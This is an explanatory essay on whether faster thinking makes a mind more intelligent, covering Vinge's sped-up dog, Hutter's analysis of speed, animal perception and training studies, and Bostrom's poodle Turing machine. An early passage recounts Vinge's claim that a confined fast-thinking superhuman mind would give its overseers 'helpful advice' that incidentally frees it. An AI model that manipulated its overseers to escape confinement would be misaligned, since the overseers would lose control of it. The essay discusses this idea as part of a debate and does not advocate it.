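# Does faster thinking make a mind more intelligent? The sped-up dog argument and its limits

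## The argument and the terms it needs

The sped-up dog argument is a thought experiment about a dog that thinks far faster than any real dog but is otherwise unchanged. People cite it to argue that faster thinking does not, by itself, make a mind more intelligent. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge posed the question behind it in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. The argument is part of a wider debate about superintelligence, which usually means a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Because computers have kept getting faster, people in that debate want to know whether a fast enough copy of a human mind would already be superintelligent, or whether something besides speed would have to change.

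### Vinge's question

The dog turns up in the middle of a dispute about prisons. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine, examine what it produced and use the results safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought this hopeless. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge had little doubt, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free. (A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters.)

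This prisoner is superhuman only in pace. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is equivalent to a human's but runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that exceeds humans in more than speed. He admitted that he could not say precisely what the strong kind would be like, but he thought the difference was profound and used a dog to convey it. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, then wrote, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no. He added that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind, and he expected better guesses from people who thought about the strong kind.

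In the NASA paper, Vinge follows the question with a bracketed sentence saying that if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind and only then ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". The revised text, which he published as *Technological Singularity* (1993), keeps the dog example but omits this sentence. So does the reprint in *The Transhumanist Reader*, to which Vinge (2013) added comments he had written in 2003. The omission matters because the sentence shows that Vinge thought speed helps a mind of the wrong design very little but may greatly help one of the right design. Without it, a reader could easily conclude that he dismissed speed altogether.

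Earlier in the paper that contains the sped-up dog argument, Vinge explains the human advantage over animals partly as a matter of speed. Natural selection tries things out in the world itself, one generation at a time, whereas humans run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He compares a further acceleration of such simulations to the gap between humans and the lower animals. This is compatible with the dog argument, despite the apparent tension, because humans became fast at this kind of problem through a change of design, which gave them an inner model of the world that they could experiment on. A mind with a poor model can still get poor results, however fast it runs the model.

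### The argument in steps

Vinge posed a question without spelling out the argument behind it. That argument goes roughly as follows, where a speed-up means running the same mind or program faster without changing its design or knowledge.

1. A speed-up alters the rate at which a mind takes its steps and nothing else about it.
2. The design of a dog's mind limits what the dog can work out, and extra time does not remove the limit.
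3. Human insights lie beyond that limit.
4. Therefore a dog's mind, at whatever speed and for however long, will not arrive at a human insight.
5. The design of a human mind also limits what a human can work out, and there are insights beyond that limit too.
6. Therefore speeding up a human mind will not produce a mind that stands to humans as humans stand to dogs.

Premise 1 only defines the word. Premises 2 and 5 are claims about actual minds, and Vinge offered no evidence for either beyond the reader's intuitions about dogs.

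The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the question a stock example. In October 1997 he asked a mailing list, in a message titled *Genius dogs*, whether a sufficiently accelerated human brain would be a superintelligence, and whether a dog's would. By August 1998 he had stated in a draft *FAQ* that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain human-equivalent. Bostrom (2003) repeated this in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, an introduction to the movement that favours enhancing humans by technology. He was more cautious about people, writing that there "might be" kinds of smartness that even very fast human brains could not reach with their current capacities. Some of these might need only larger or better-connected networks of neurons, and others a wholesale reorganisation of the mind.

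Bostrom also conceded that the distinction between a faster mind and a smarter one might not be clear-cut. A human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything that a computer can. The 1997 discussion extended the thought to dogs serving as the parts of a computer, where a simple mind runs a clever program. Someone could therefore accept premise 2 but reject premise 5, on the view that humans have crossed some threshold that dogs have not, and that the remaining limits past it are mostly time and paper. The dog example can't settle whether that view is right, because the dog is below the threshold either way.

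Allsop (1998) objected from the other direction, to premise 2. He pointed out that the atoms and molecules on the early Earth were certainly less intelligent than a dog, yet with enough time and enough parallel trials they produced both dogs and humans. On this reasoning, if time alone could do that for something with no mind, it could do the same for a dog. But evolution kept changing the design. Each generation differed a little from the last, and selection kept the differences that worked. Allsop more or less saw this, since he proposed counting the dog's DNA as part of its total intelligence. But the dog in the argument has a fixed design, so a lineage of dogs that breeds and changes is a different case. His example supports Vinge's bracketed suggestion of rewiring the dog's mind first and then giving it time.

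The idea that a mind is limited by its design rather than its speed is older than Vinge's paper. *The Minds of Dogs* (1977), a memo filed under the initials of the artificial-intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, treats it as a research question about what information structures a mind needs to solve a given kind of problem. The memo then describes a puzzle for imaginary dogs involving four dog houses, each with a light and a heater. The research question doesn't include speed. This is a sensible way to study minds, but it assumes premise 2 without confirming it.

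### Three meanings of "more intelligent"

When Bostrom put his question to the mailing list, Yudkowsky (1997), a writer on machine intelligence, replied that the accelerated brain is a superintelligence if intelligence means exaflops (billions of billions of arithmetic operations per second), but not if it means smartness. Sandberg (1997) made a more useful distinction between the ability to come up with good solutions and the ability to solve many problems in a given period. He held that a speed-up increases only the second ability, and that the uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia".

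Two meanings are not quite enough, however, because most thinking has a deadline. "More intelligent" can mean any of these:

- **Better answers with no time limit.** This is quality of thought: how good a mind's answers are when time is not what holds it back.
- **Better answers by a deadline.** The mind has an hour, or a season, and what counts is how good the answer is when time runs out.
- **More answers per hour.** The answers are no better, but there are more of them.

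Suppose a mind works on one problem, and let $q(s)$ be the quality of its best answer after $s$ hours of thinking at its normal pace. With a deadline of $T$ hours, the mind reaches quality $q(T)$ at its normal pace and $q(kT)$ when sped up by a factor of $k$. With no deadline, its answers level off at the same quality either way, because the speed-up moves the mind along the curve $q$ faster without changing the curve.

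If premise 2 is right, the dog's curve levels off below any human insight, and more speed will not raise that level. So the example refutes the claim that a speed-up improves quality of thought. Speed still raises output per hour. A dog that can sort toys by smell will sort a thousand times as many at a thousand times normal speed, if the toys arrive fast enough. With a deadline $T$, whether $q(kT)$ beats $q(T)$ depends on whether the curve is still rising at $T$, which varies with the problem and the mind. Sandberg's verdict that speed increases only quantity is therefore true without a deadline, but false when a deadline stops a mind that would have done better with longer to think.

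One could measure the shape of the curve for humans. Finney, in another reply to Bostrom, wondered whether a person whose mind ran a million times faster would be a superintelligence using only his native abilities. A rough test would be to give an average person unlimited time on the hardest puzzles from an IQ test. If the person eventually solves them all, an IQ test partly measures speed. If the person is stuck at the same place after a month as after an afternoon, a faster brain would just have got stuck there sooner.

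### Speeding up the mind, the surroundings or both

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers the world around the fast mind as well as the mind itself. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a paper on whether runaway growth of machine intelligence is possible, he describes an agent interacting with an environment and asks what changes when both speed up, or only one does.

The basic result takes a few lines. Treat a mind as something that moves in steps. At step $n$ it is in some state $s_n$, it receives an input $x_n$, and it moves to a new state and gives an output:

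$$s_{n+1} = f(s_n, x_n), \qquad y_n = g(s_n, x_n).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are the mind's design, and the starting state $s_0$ holds whatever it already knows. Clock time appears nowhere. Run the mind $k$ times faster and give it the same inputs in the same order, and it passes through the same states and gives the same outputs. An output that used to come at time $t$ now comes at time $t/k$. (If the mind makes some choices by chance, read "the same odds" for "the same outputs".)

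Now suppose that the surroundings speed up by the same factor as the mind. Under this uniform speed-up, the mind's inputs are the same as before, because the world responds to each action in the same way and, by the mind's own sense of time, just as quickly. Hutter concludes that there is no net effect if no external clock measures absolute time. Sandberg (2018) makes the same point about time in general, arguing that if everything sped up equally there would be no change, since a speed-up means that some events happen more often relative to others. Hutter adds that if the inhabitants of an accelerated virtual world could see out of it, they would notice the outside slowing down, and the people there would look slower to them but not dumber.

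If only the mind speeds up, its inputs change. A mind that samples the world $k$ times as often receives roughly the old sequence of inputs with each item repeated $k$ times. Hutter describes the agent as deprived of information from its own perspective, but with more capacity to think about what it has observed. He expects it to become more reflective and make better decisions. He suspects, less confidently, that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

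If only the surroundings speed up, the effect is the same as slowing the mind down, and Hutter argues that this need not make the mind dumber. His example is a person whose colleagues respond very slowly. If the colleagues speed up, the person gets more done and knows more at each decision. This benefit also has a limit, because a mind with limited computation can search through only so much information before the next decision is due.

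The effect of speed depends on whether it is measured per hour of real time or per hour of the mind's own time. In real time, Hutter counts both a faster mind and faster surroundings as gains, because the first brings more reasoning and the second more information. In the mind's own time, he finds a trade-off in which slower surroundings make decisions better reasoned but less informed, and faster surroundings do the reverse. People talking casually about fast minds often count the extra reasoning in real time but overlook the information lost per hour of the mind's own time.

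### A thousand dog years in one working day

Vinge gave no figure for the dog's speed, but his slow masters suggest a factor of a million. A thousand years is about 8.77 million hours, so at that speed a thousand dog years pass in about 8.8 hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the same arithmetic for human minds. An emulated brain sped up a million times would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

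| Speed of the dog's mind | Real time for a thousand dog years | How long one ordinary second seems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 100 years | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 1 year | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 times | 5 weeks | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.8 hours | 11.6 days |

Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed that watches a friend's dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for several hours, though a one-metre fall would seem to take about an hour and a quarter. At a million times normal speed, according to *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, watching someone walk to work would be like watching grass grow.

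In that position, the dog has a mind that runs a million times too fast for the ordinary house it lives in. A thrown ball that is in the air for two seconds stays there for 23 days of the dog's time, and a half-second command takes nearly six days to hear. Over its thousand years, the dog receives 8.8 hours of new experience. Experience here means the information a mind has received from its surroundings or from practice, as distinct from time spent thinking. If the dog reaches no human insights, the design of its mind may not be the reason. A newborn human's mind given the same 8.8 hours over a thousand years would presumably not reach any either. This version of the experiment therefore doesn't show whether the dog fails because its mind is limited or because it has had too little experience.

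The other option is to speed up the dog's world to match, so that there are enough meals, smells, walks and other dogs to fill a thousand years. This is a uniform speed-up, so the same inputs give the same outputs. Whatever the fast dog works out by the end of the working day, an ordinary dog that did not age would work out in a thousand years. If a dog's life lasts twelve years, that is about 83 lifetimes. Speed therefore makes no difference to what the dog learns, and the remaining question is whether a dog that keeps its memories for a thousand years would go on learning or stop.

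In a passage about human immortality, Vinge writes that a mind whose capacity never grows cannot live indefinitely, and that within a few millennia it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. A dog would probably start repeating itself sooner, though this is an untested guess about memory and learning. Vinge's figures are also loose. He says that his weakly superhuman prisoner would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but at a million times normal speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years, far longer than the few millennia after which he expects the tape loop.

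The phrase "doggy living" suggests that Vinge had the fast world in mind, since living requires things to happen. But his prisoner is a fast mind in a slow world, and Vinge doesn't mention the change. The prisoner can cope with the slow world because he enters the house as an educated adult with decades of experience to think over, and an escape plan may need little more than that. When a problem needs new facts, he is as badly off as the dog, because he has to wait for them, as a fast scientist waits for a slow experiment.

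### Why the line is hard to draw

Hutter holds that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He gives the example of two programs that produce the same output for every input, one faster than the other. Most people would hesitate to call the faster one more intelligent. Hutter does not settle for the conclusion that speed and intelligence are separate quantities, and his reason is a common type of program.

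An anytime algorithm is a procedure that can stop at any moment and tends to give better answers the longer it runs. Many artificial intelligence programs work this way, and faster hardware improves their decisions at every deadline without any change to the program. Hutter notes that in simple, well-defined settings, usually search and planning, some of these algorithms reach the best possible answer if they run forever. In more realistic settings, usually involving learning, they level off below it. He concludes that "it is non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence".

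Two games from the same paper show that the benefit of speed depends on the problem. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that is easy to find, so in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, a speed explosion would not increase intelligence. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no computer could finish that search. A chess player that relies on search can therefore keep improving as long as its speed keeps increasing.

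This is a problem for anyone who takes the sped-up dog to show that speed doesn't matter. With no time limit, the slow chess searcher and the fast one have the same quality of thought, since both would eventually play perfectly. But nobody will ever see them do so, because every game has a deadline, and at every deadline the fast one is ahead. If a mind's performance keeps improving with more thinking time for longer than anyone can wait, calling a faster version "no more intelligent, only faster" is correct by definition but of little practical use to an opponent.

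Yet Hutter does not think speed explains the differences between animals. "Humans are not faster but more intelligent than dogs," he writes, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, not just faster. He offers this as an observation, without measurements, and says nobody can pinpoint the human advantage, though he mentions technology, consciousness and domination over other species as candidates. In the terms used above, he thinks the curves for worms, dogs and humans level off at different heights. The chess searcher shows only that some curves take a very long time to level off.

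### Speed and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book replaced Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity with terms that are now more common. A speed superintelligence has the abilities of a typical human mind but uses them far faster, according to Pablo's paraphrase of the book in *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*. Speed superintelligence means the same thing as weak superhumanity. Quality superintelligence is close to strong superhumanity, and its definition has the same gap, because it doesn't say what the qualitative difference is. Bostrom filled this gap much as Vinge had, by pointing to the difference between humans and other animals. He also pointed to the difference between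 people who have a particular mental capability and people who lack it.

The book has a further category, collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares the categories to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The notes also give an example of a task where one fast mind beats a crowd. Someone searching the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed will find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once at normal speed will find it only a bit sooner than one.

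The difference is in serial depth, the number of steps that can happen one after another, each using the result of the last. If a calculation has a thousand steps and each needs the answer to the one before, nine extra processors don't shorten it, but a tenfold speed-up finishes it in a tenth of the time. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist, overlooked this when he said in a lecture that raw speed "can always be ramped up with enough parallelism". Parallelism can substitute for speed only when the work splits into independent parts. Wilks's larger point was that it is hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence, and that a large memory with good retrieval might matter more. That is more plausible, at least as a claim about quality of thought.

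Bostrom thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others. A fast enough human-level mind, for instance, could use its extra centuries to work out how to build a better mind. The comparison between a fast dog and a fast human is weakest here, because no dog could rewire its own mind at any speed. In Vinge's parenthetical remark, somebody else has to rewire the dog. A fast human might manage the rewiring alone, and would then be strongly superhuman despite having started with only extra speed.

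## Quick animals: fast perception, training and the gap to humans

Nobody has sped up a dog's mind, but animals already differ in how quickly they see and react. Humans don't rank near the top for speed. If quickness were most of what separates people from dogs, they should, and quicker species should tend to be better problem solvers.

### How finely animals see time

A flashing lamp looks steady if it flashes fast enough. The rate at which it starts to look steady is called the critical flicker fusion frequency, measured in flashes per second (hertz), and biologists use it to compare how finely visual systems resolve time. In *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013) gathered published values for 34 vertebrate species. Some values came from training experiments. For example, a chicken earned food by picking the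 correct one of two windows, one flickering and one steady, until the flicker was too fast for it to tell them apart. Others came from recordings of the retina's electrical response to a flashing light.

| Species | Flicker fusion (hertz) | Brain mass (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 3.6 |
| Pigeon | 100 | 2.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 95 | 92 |
| Dog | 80 | 80 |
| Green iguana | 80 | 0.6 |
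| Human | 60 | 1,300 |
| Cat | 55 | 28 |
| Brown rat | 39 | 2.3 |

On these figures, a dog's eye resolves a third more flashes per second than a human's, and a ground squirrel's resolves twice as many as a human's. An iguana's eye resolves as many as a dog's, although the iguana's brain is less than a hundredth the size of the dog's.

Body size, metabolic rate and the light a species lives in predicted the values well. Small animals with fast metabolisms that are active in daylight see fastest. Living in dim light is associated with a value about 41 hertz lower, and a tenfold higher metabolic rate per gram with a value about 13 hertz higher. When Healy and colleagues added brain mass for the 28 species that had a figure, the other effects did not change. Their explanation for the pattern is that fast sampling uses energy, and a large animal can't turn quickly enough to benefit from it.

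Fast vision helps an animal chase, flee and catch prey. One species of tiger beetle has vision too slow to track its prey while running, so it has to stop, find the prey again and resume the chase. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* includes a film of two flies chasing each other, slowed down to suggest how they might look to a flycatcher. Seeing flies this way is an advantage for a bird that eats them, but it only gives the bird's mind more input per second and doesn't change how the mind processes it. *The speed of sight* notes that a lower temporal resolution may even be better for some visual tasks, such as predicting the path of slow objects and pooling light in dim conditions.

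The exact gap between dog and human is less certain than the general picture. Healy and colleagues flagged that the dog's value came from a method that may have missed the true maximum. Human values vary a great deal with equipment and method. *Critical flicker fusion frequency* (2025) cites studies with ranges of about 10 to 60 hertz and 50 to 90 hertz, and gives 35 to 40 as typical for normal adults. *A flashing light may not be that flashy* (2022), a review of many more species, reports its highest value, 300 to 500 hertz, for a beetle, but the experimenters measured it from the beetle's pit organ and acknowledged that it was inaccurate. Still, pigeons and ground squirrels have higher values than people even on the high human figures, though nobody credits them with more insight.

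### Ayumu and the vanishing numerals

Flicker fusion concerns vision. The chimpanzee Ayumu seemed to beat people at a task closer to thought, and his case shows how easily an observer can mistake the effects of training for greater mental capacity.

*Acquisition and memory of sequence order in young and adult chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2009) describes how Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, learned his numerals. In April 2004, when he was nearly four, the researchers began teaching him, two other young chimpanzees and three adults to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. A correct trial earned a small piece of apple or half a raisin. The animals started with 1 and 2, and got a new numeral each time they had mastered the last. Most of them worked for about half an hour a day, five or six days a week, and they needed between 551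 and 944 sessions to reach 9. Ayumu spent 448 sessions on new sequences alone, or some 22,000 trials at about 50 per session.

Ayumu's skill was narrower than it looked. When Inoue and Matsuzawa presented sequences that began with a numeral other than 1, such as 7, 8, 9, every chimpanzee did worse, although these were the ends of sequences it already knew. Ayumu needed 82 further sessions to master them, the most of the five animals that went through this stage. After that, all five could order numerals with gaps between them, so by then they had learned something more flexible than a fixed chain.

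In the memory test that followed, the remaining numerals turned into white squares as soon as the animal touched the lowest one. Ayumu eventually reached all nine numerals. The other two young chimpanzees reached seven and six, and the two adults reached four.

Ayumu became famous for a timed version of the task. Five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the right order. According to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, university students and Ayumu both got about 80 per cent right at 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, too short for a human to shift their gaze around the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed near 80. Inoue and Matsuzawa published this comparison in 2007 and took it as evidence that young chimpanzees have a better memory of this kind than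 adult humans.

Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, pointed out that Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the humans had not practised at all. They gave two people practice, and both matched him. Cook and Wilson then trained two students who did even better. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reported that the trained humans scored 90 per cent and Ayumu 80. People have remembered the first result better than the correction. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, retracted his 2012 blog post *Chimps 1, Humans 0*, which he had written without knowing that the follow-up work existed.

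Practice closed a gap that had looked like a difference between species. The trained students did not have faster brains than the untrained ones, and they did not see the numerals for longer.

Matsuzawa still partly defends the claim. In *Primate Memory*, he accepts that people improve with practice but says that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on all nine numerals. Nine numerals are harder than five, so he and his critics may both be right. Practice also doesn't explain why the young chimpanzees beat adults with the same training. A comparison of three animals against two is weak evidence, but it does suggest that age matters.

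Researchers also dispute how much Ayumu's skill reflects memory in general. Read and colleagues doubt that the task measures working memory (the handful of items a mind can hold and use at once), because a brief after-image of the screen might be enough to complete it. From other tasks, they estimate that chimpanzees hold about two items, plus or minus one, against about seven for adult humans. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a better result. When chimpanzees searched boxes for food, the best remembered at least four items, and one young animal remembered more than seven.

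Whichever estimate is closer, the chimpanzees' skill did not extend far. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that when researchers extended the numerals to 19, the animals had trouble ordering five of them, such as 5, 8, 12, 14 and 19, even when all five stayed visible. A child who understands how two-digit numbers work doesn't need such practice for each new range of numbers.

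### What years of training gave two dogs

Training border collies is the nearest thing to a test of what a dog's mind can do with a lot of time and a patient teacher. One border collie, Rico, gradually learned about 200 names as his owners put balls and toys around their apartment and asked him to fetch particular ones. To rule out unconscious hints from the owners, researchers tested him in a laboratory, where he got 37 of 40 items right, according to Scientific American's *Fido Found to Be Wiz with Words*. Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, also found that he could work out a new name by exclusion. When he heard an unfamiliar word, he fetched the one unfamiliar object among familiar ones, and he could still retrieve such objects four weeks later.

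They called this "fast mapping", the term for a young child's quick guess at what a new word means. HealthDay's *Dog Sheds Light on Language Development* reports that the psychologist Paul Bloom thought Rico might have learned a fetching routine that involved the word, rather than the word itself.

Research on the next border collie, Chaser, partly answered him. John Pilley, a retired psychologist, bought her as a puppy in 2004 and trained her five hours a day for three years, according to The American Scholar's *Learning From Chaser*. Pilley and Reid (2010), in *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, report that she learned and retained the names of 1,022 objects. They then gave her random combinations of three commands and three names. She carried out the right command on the right object, which she could not have done if each name had meant only "fetch this". She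 also learned three common nouns, each covering a category of objects, so she could treat one toy as having more than one name.

Chaser was taught for five hours a day for three years, or about 5,500 hours, which is more than five hours for each name she learned. She also learned a few commands and three categories. The most complicated message she followed in these experiments was a command combined with a name. *Word Generalization by a Dog* observes that she knew about as many words as very young children. But by preschool age, children know thousands of words, and they use them to ask questions and tell people things.

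Chaser's training ended at 1,022 names, which may be far below the most she could learn. At the same pace, a thousand years of lessons would give her about 340,000 names if she remembered them all, which is doubtful. Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024), in *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, tested five gifted dogs on 12 names two years after they had learned them, and the dogs remembered between three and nine. But even if Chaser remembered all 340,000, she would only have more of what she already had. Speeding up the dog, the toys and Professor Pilley a million times would get her through the original three years in about a minute and a half, and she would still know 1,022 names at the end.

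Most pet dogs show no sign of knowing the names of objects, whatever their owners believe, according to *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* (2023). So Rico and Chaser needed both unusual training and some unusual quality of their own, which nobody has yet identified.

Dogs have far fewer neurons in their cerebral cortex than people do. For *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017), Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in samples under a microscope, and used a stain to identify those from neurons. They found 429 million cortical neurons in a small mixed-breed dog and about 625 million in a golden retriever, an average of 528 million. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) puts the human figure at about 16 billion, roughly 30 times as many. The averages from three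 human studies range from 10 to 21 billion, so the true ratio could be from about 19 to 40.

The neuron count fits the view that dogs lack neural machinery rather than speed, but it doesn't prove it on its own. A brown bear's cortex weighs nine times as much as a cat's but has about the same number of neurons, so mass can be a misleading measure, and neuron counts may be misleading in other ways. The effect of brain size within one species is also easy to overrate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that the mathematician John von Neumann produced far more than twice the average scientist's work without a brain even twice the average size.

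### One dog against all of humanity

Using this evidence to support the dog argument has a weakness. Vinge asked whether a dog would reach a "human insight", but hardly any human insight is the work of one person. A person who proves a theorem has had years of schooling in a language and notation that other people invented, while the dog has had none. A fairer comparison would be with a person who grew up without language or teachers, and it is far from clear how much such a person would work out in a thousand years.

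Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees to ask whether better minds could keep bringing gains as large as the gain from chimpanzee to human. Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but there are also many more humans, and they communicate much better. The more of this difference we attribute to numbers and writing, the less we can attribute to the individual brain.

Arguing both sides, he first replies that the causes work jointly. Even with a device that copied skills directly from one brain to another, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He then counters that this may be true, but no single human brain discovered and harnessed electricity. Speech and writing let thinking add up across people and centuries. If that ability is a threshold, humanity has already crossed it and can't gain from crossing it again.

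But humans may be only just over the threshold, or in Yudkowsky's terms, 1 per cent of the way over it rather than 99. They can't transfer a complete skill from one person to another, or make a thousand copies of Einstein that share their thoughts.

The next reply is that the first 1 per cent may be worth more than the rest. A crude formula shows how. Suppose a group of $N$ minds passes on a fraction $c$ of its work, and its useful output is $cN$, but never less than what one mind can do alone:

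$$\text{output} = \max(1,\; cN).$$

A thousand minds that pass on 1 per cent have an output of 10, compared with 1 for a hundred million minds that pass on nothing. But a hundred million minds that pass on 1 per cent have an output of a million, compared with only 1,000 for a thousand minds that pass on everything. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison without a formula and says the result depends on the details of the assumptions. His last rejoinder is that the printing press, which only made sharing more efficient, seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did, which is odd if crossing the threshold was what mattered.

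Yudkowsky also considers a shorter version of the argument, applied to generality, the ability to think about many kinds of thing. Humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps a mind that can do this can think about anything. He finds this much weaker than the argument from communication, because plenty of humans have tried and failed to understand linear algebra. Whether an animal could in principle carry out any computation, given endless time, is a separate question from whether it would understand one. He is quite willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some thresholds, but extremely sceptical that none lie ahead. He also admits that such thresholds are hard to confirm or refute from records of growth.

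Chimpanzees are a useful case because they do have traditions. At Bossou in Guinea they crack oil-palm nuts with a stone hammer on a stone anvil. At Gombe in Tanzania they have the stones and the nuts but, Matsuzawa reports, nobody has seen them do it. Young chimpanzees at Bossou take until the age of four or five to learn, by watching adults who tolerate them but don't teach. About a quarter never learn, and instead hit a nut on the anvil with a fist or a nut on the ground with a stone. Read and colleagues think these animals can't hold anvil, nut and hammer in mind together. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, where fixed tree roots serve as anvils, all the chimpanzees learn. If this conjecture is right, what a group can pass on depends on what each member can hold in mind, so culture and individual capacity are not rival explanations.

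In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about the physical world, such as space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as learning from a demonstration or following a pointing finger, the children were well ahead of both kinds of ape. This is what we would expect if humans start with a special talent for learning from others and later use it to gain much of their advantage on other problems. But the children had already spent two and a half years among people who talked to them, so the tests don't isolate what they were born with.

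Read and colleagues describe a later experiment by Hanus and colleagues that shows the gap widening with age. A peanut sits in a fixed tube too narrow for a hand, and getting it out requires adding water until it floats up. In one condition the peanut is already floating on a little water, and in the other the tube is dry.

| Group | Success with some water in the tube | Success with a dry tube |
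|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 24% | 0% |
| Children aged 4 | 17% | 0% |
| Children aged 6 | 50% | 33% |
| Children aged 8 | 75% | 42% |

The children had a pitcher, while the chimpanzees had to carry water in their mouths and spit it into the tube. Even so, the four-year-olds did no better than the chimpanzees, though the eight-year-olds did far better. Each group had only 12 children. Between four and eight, a child's brain matures and the child takes in four more years of other people's knowledge, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

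The culture explanation suggests another version of Vinge's experiment, which speeds up a whole community of dogs together with its surroundings. Because everything speeds up equally, the community's thousand years would go as they do for ordinary dogs. Dogs have lived in groups and with people for far longer than that without building up a body of knowledge, and the best-taught dog on record learned the names of her toys. This history is not quite the same experiment, because ordinary dogs die and take what they have learned with them, but it counts against the idea that dogs lack only company.

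## Bostrom's twenty poodles: a simple mind running a clever program

Dogs may not build up knowledge of their own, but they might be able to follow instructions that someone cleverer wrote. In October 1997, Bostrom sent his question about sped-up human and dog brains to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, and included a recipe for getting works of genius out of twenty poodles. He wanted comments for a paper he was writing on superintelligence, probably *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The next day he admitted that the message was "rather silly", but it drew good replies because it separates the speed of a mind from the quality of the program it runs.

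### A computer made of dogs

The poodles act as a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has a long tape divided into squares, each with one symbol on it, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. One rule might be "in state 3, on reading a B, write an A, move left and go to state 5".

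Some of these machines are universal. *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* defines a universal machine as one that can exactly imitate any other Turing machine when given the right string of symbols. Running a new program requires a new tape but no change to the machine's table of rules. That table can be very short. According to Princeton's *5.3 Universality*, Minsky discovered a universal machine in 1962 with seven states and four symbols, so it needs at most 28 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Chaser the border collie learned 1,022 names, so a poodle could probably learn 28 responses.

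The argument also relies on the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following mechanical rules. Bostrom inferred that whatever a brain does is computable too, setting aside the physicist Roger Penrose's argument to the contrary. This inference needs a stronger premise, because the thesis is about following rules and a brain is a physical object. The physicist David Deutsch gives one in an article for the Oxford Martin School, where he says the laws of physics imply that a computer can in principle emulate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as we like. If so, some program imitates the brain of a genius, and anyone who can work a universal machine can run it, given enough time and tape.

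In Bostrom's recipe, each poodle first trains for a few months to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw. Someone then uploads the dogs' brains, copying them into software, and runs the copies on a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. The computer stimulates the dogs' virtual optic nerves and reads their answers from their virtual motor nerves as they run up and down a virtual tape. The instructions are on one side of the tape, so the dogs don't need to remember them. The tape holds either a "universal intelligence algorithm", a simple general procedure that Bostrom thought might produce intelligence, or a simulation of an uploaded human genius.

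Bostrom wanted twenty dogs because a bored dog makes mistakes, but twenty dogs won't all get bored at once. The answer that most of them give counts as the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. He didn't say how often a dog would be wrong. Suppose each dog errs with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the dogs that err all give the same wrong answer. The vote ties or goes wrong with probability

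$$\sum_{j=10}^{20}\binom{20}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{20-j}.$$

If each dog is wrong one time in ten, the vote fails about once in 140,000 steps, which would ruin any long computation. If each is wrong one time in a hundred, it fails about once in 600 trillion. (Independence is generous, since dogs with the same training would probably find the same steps confusing.)

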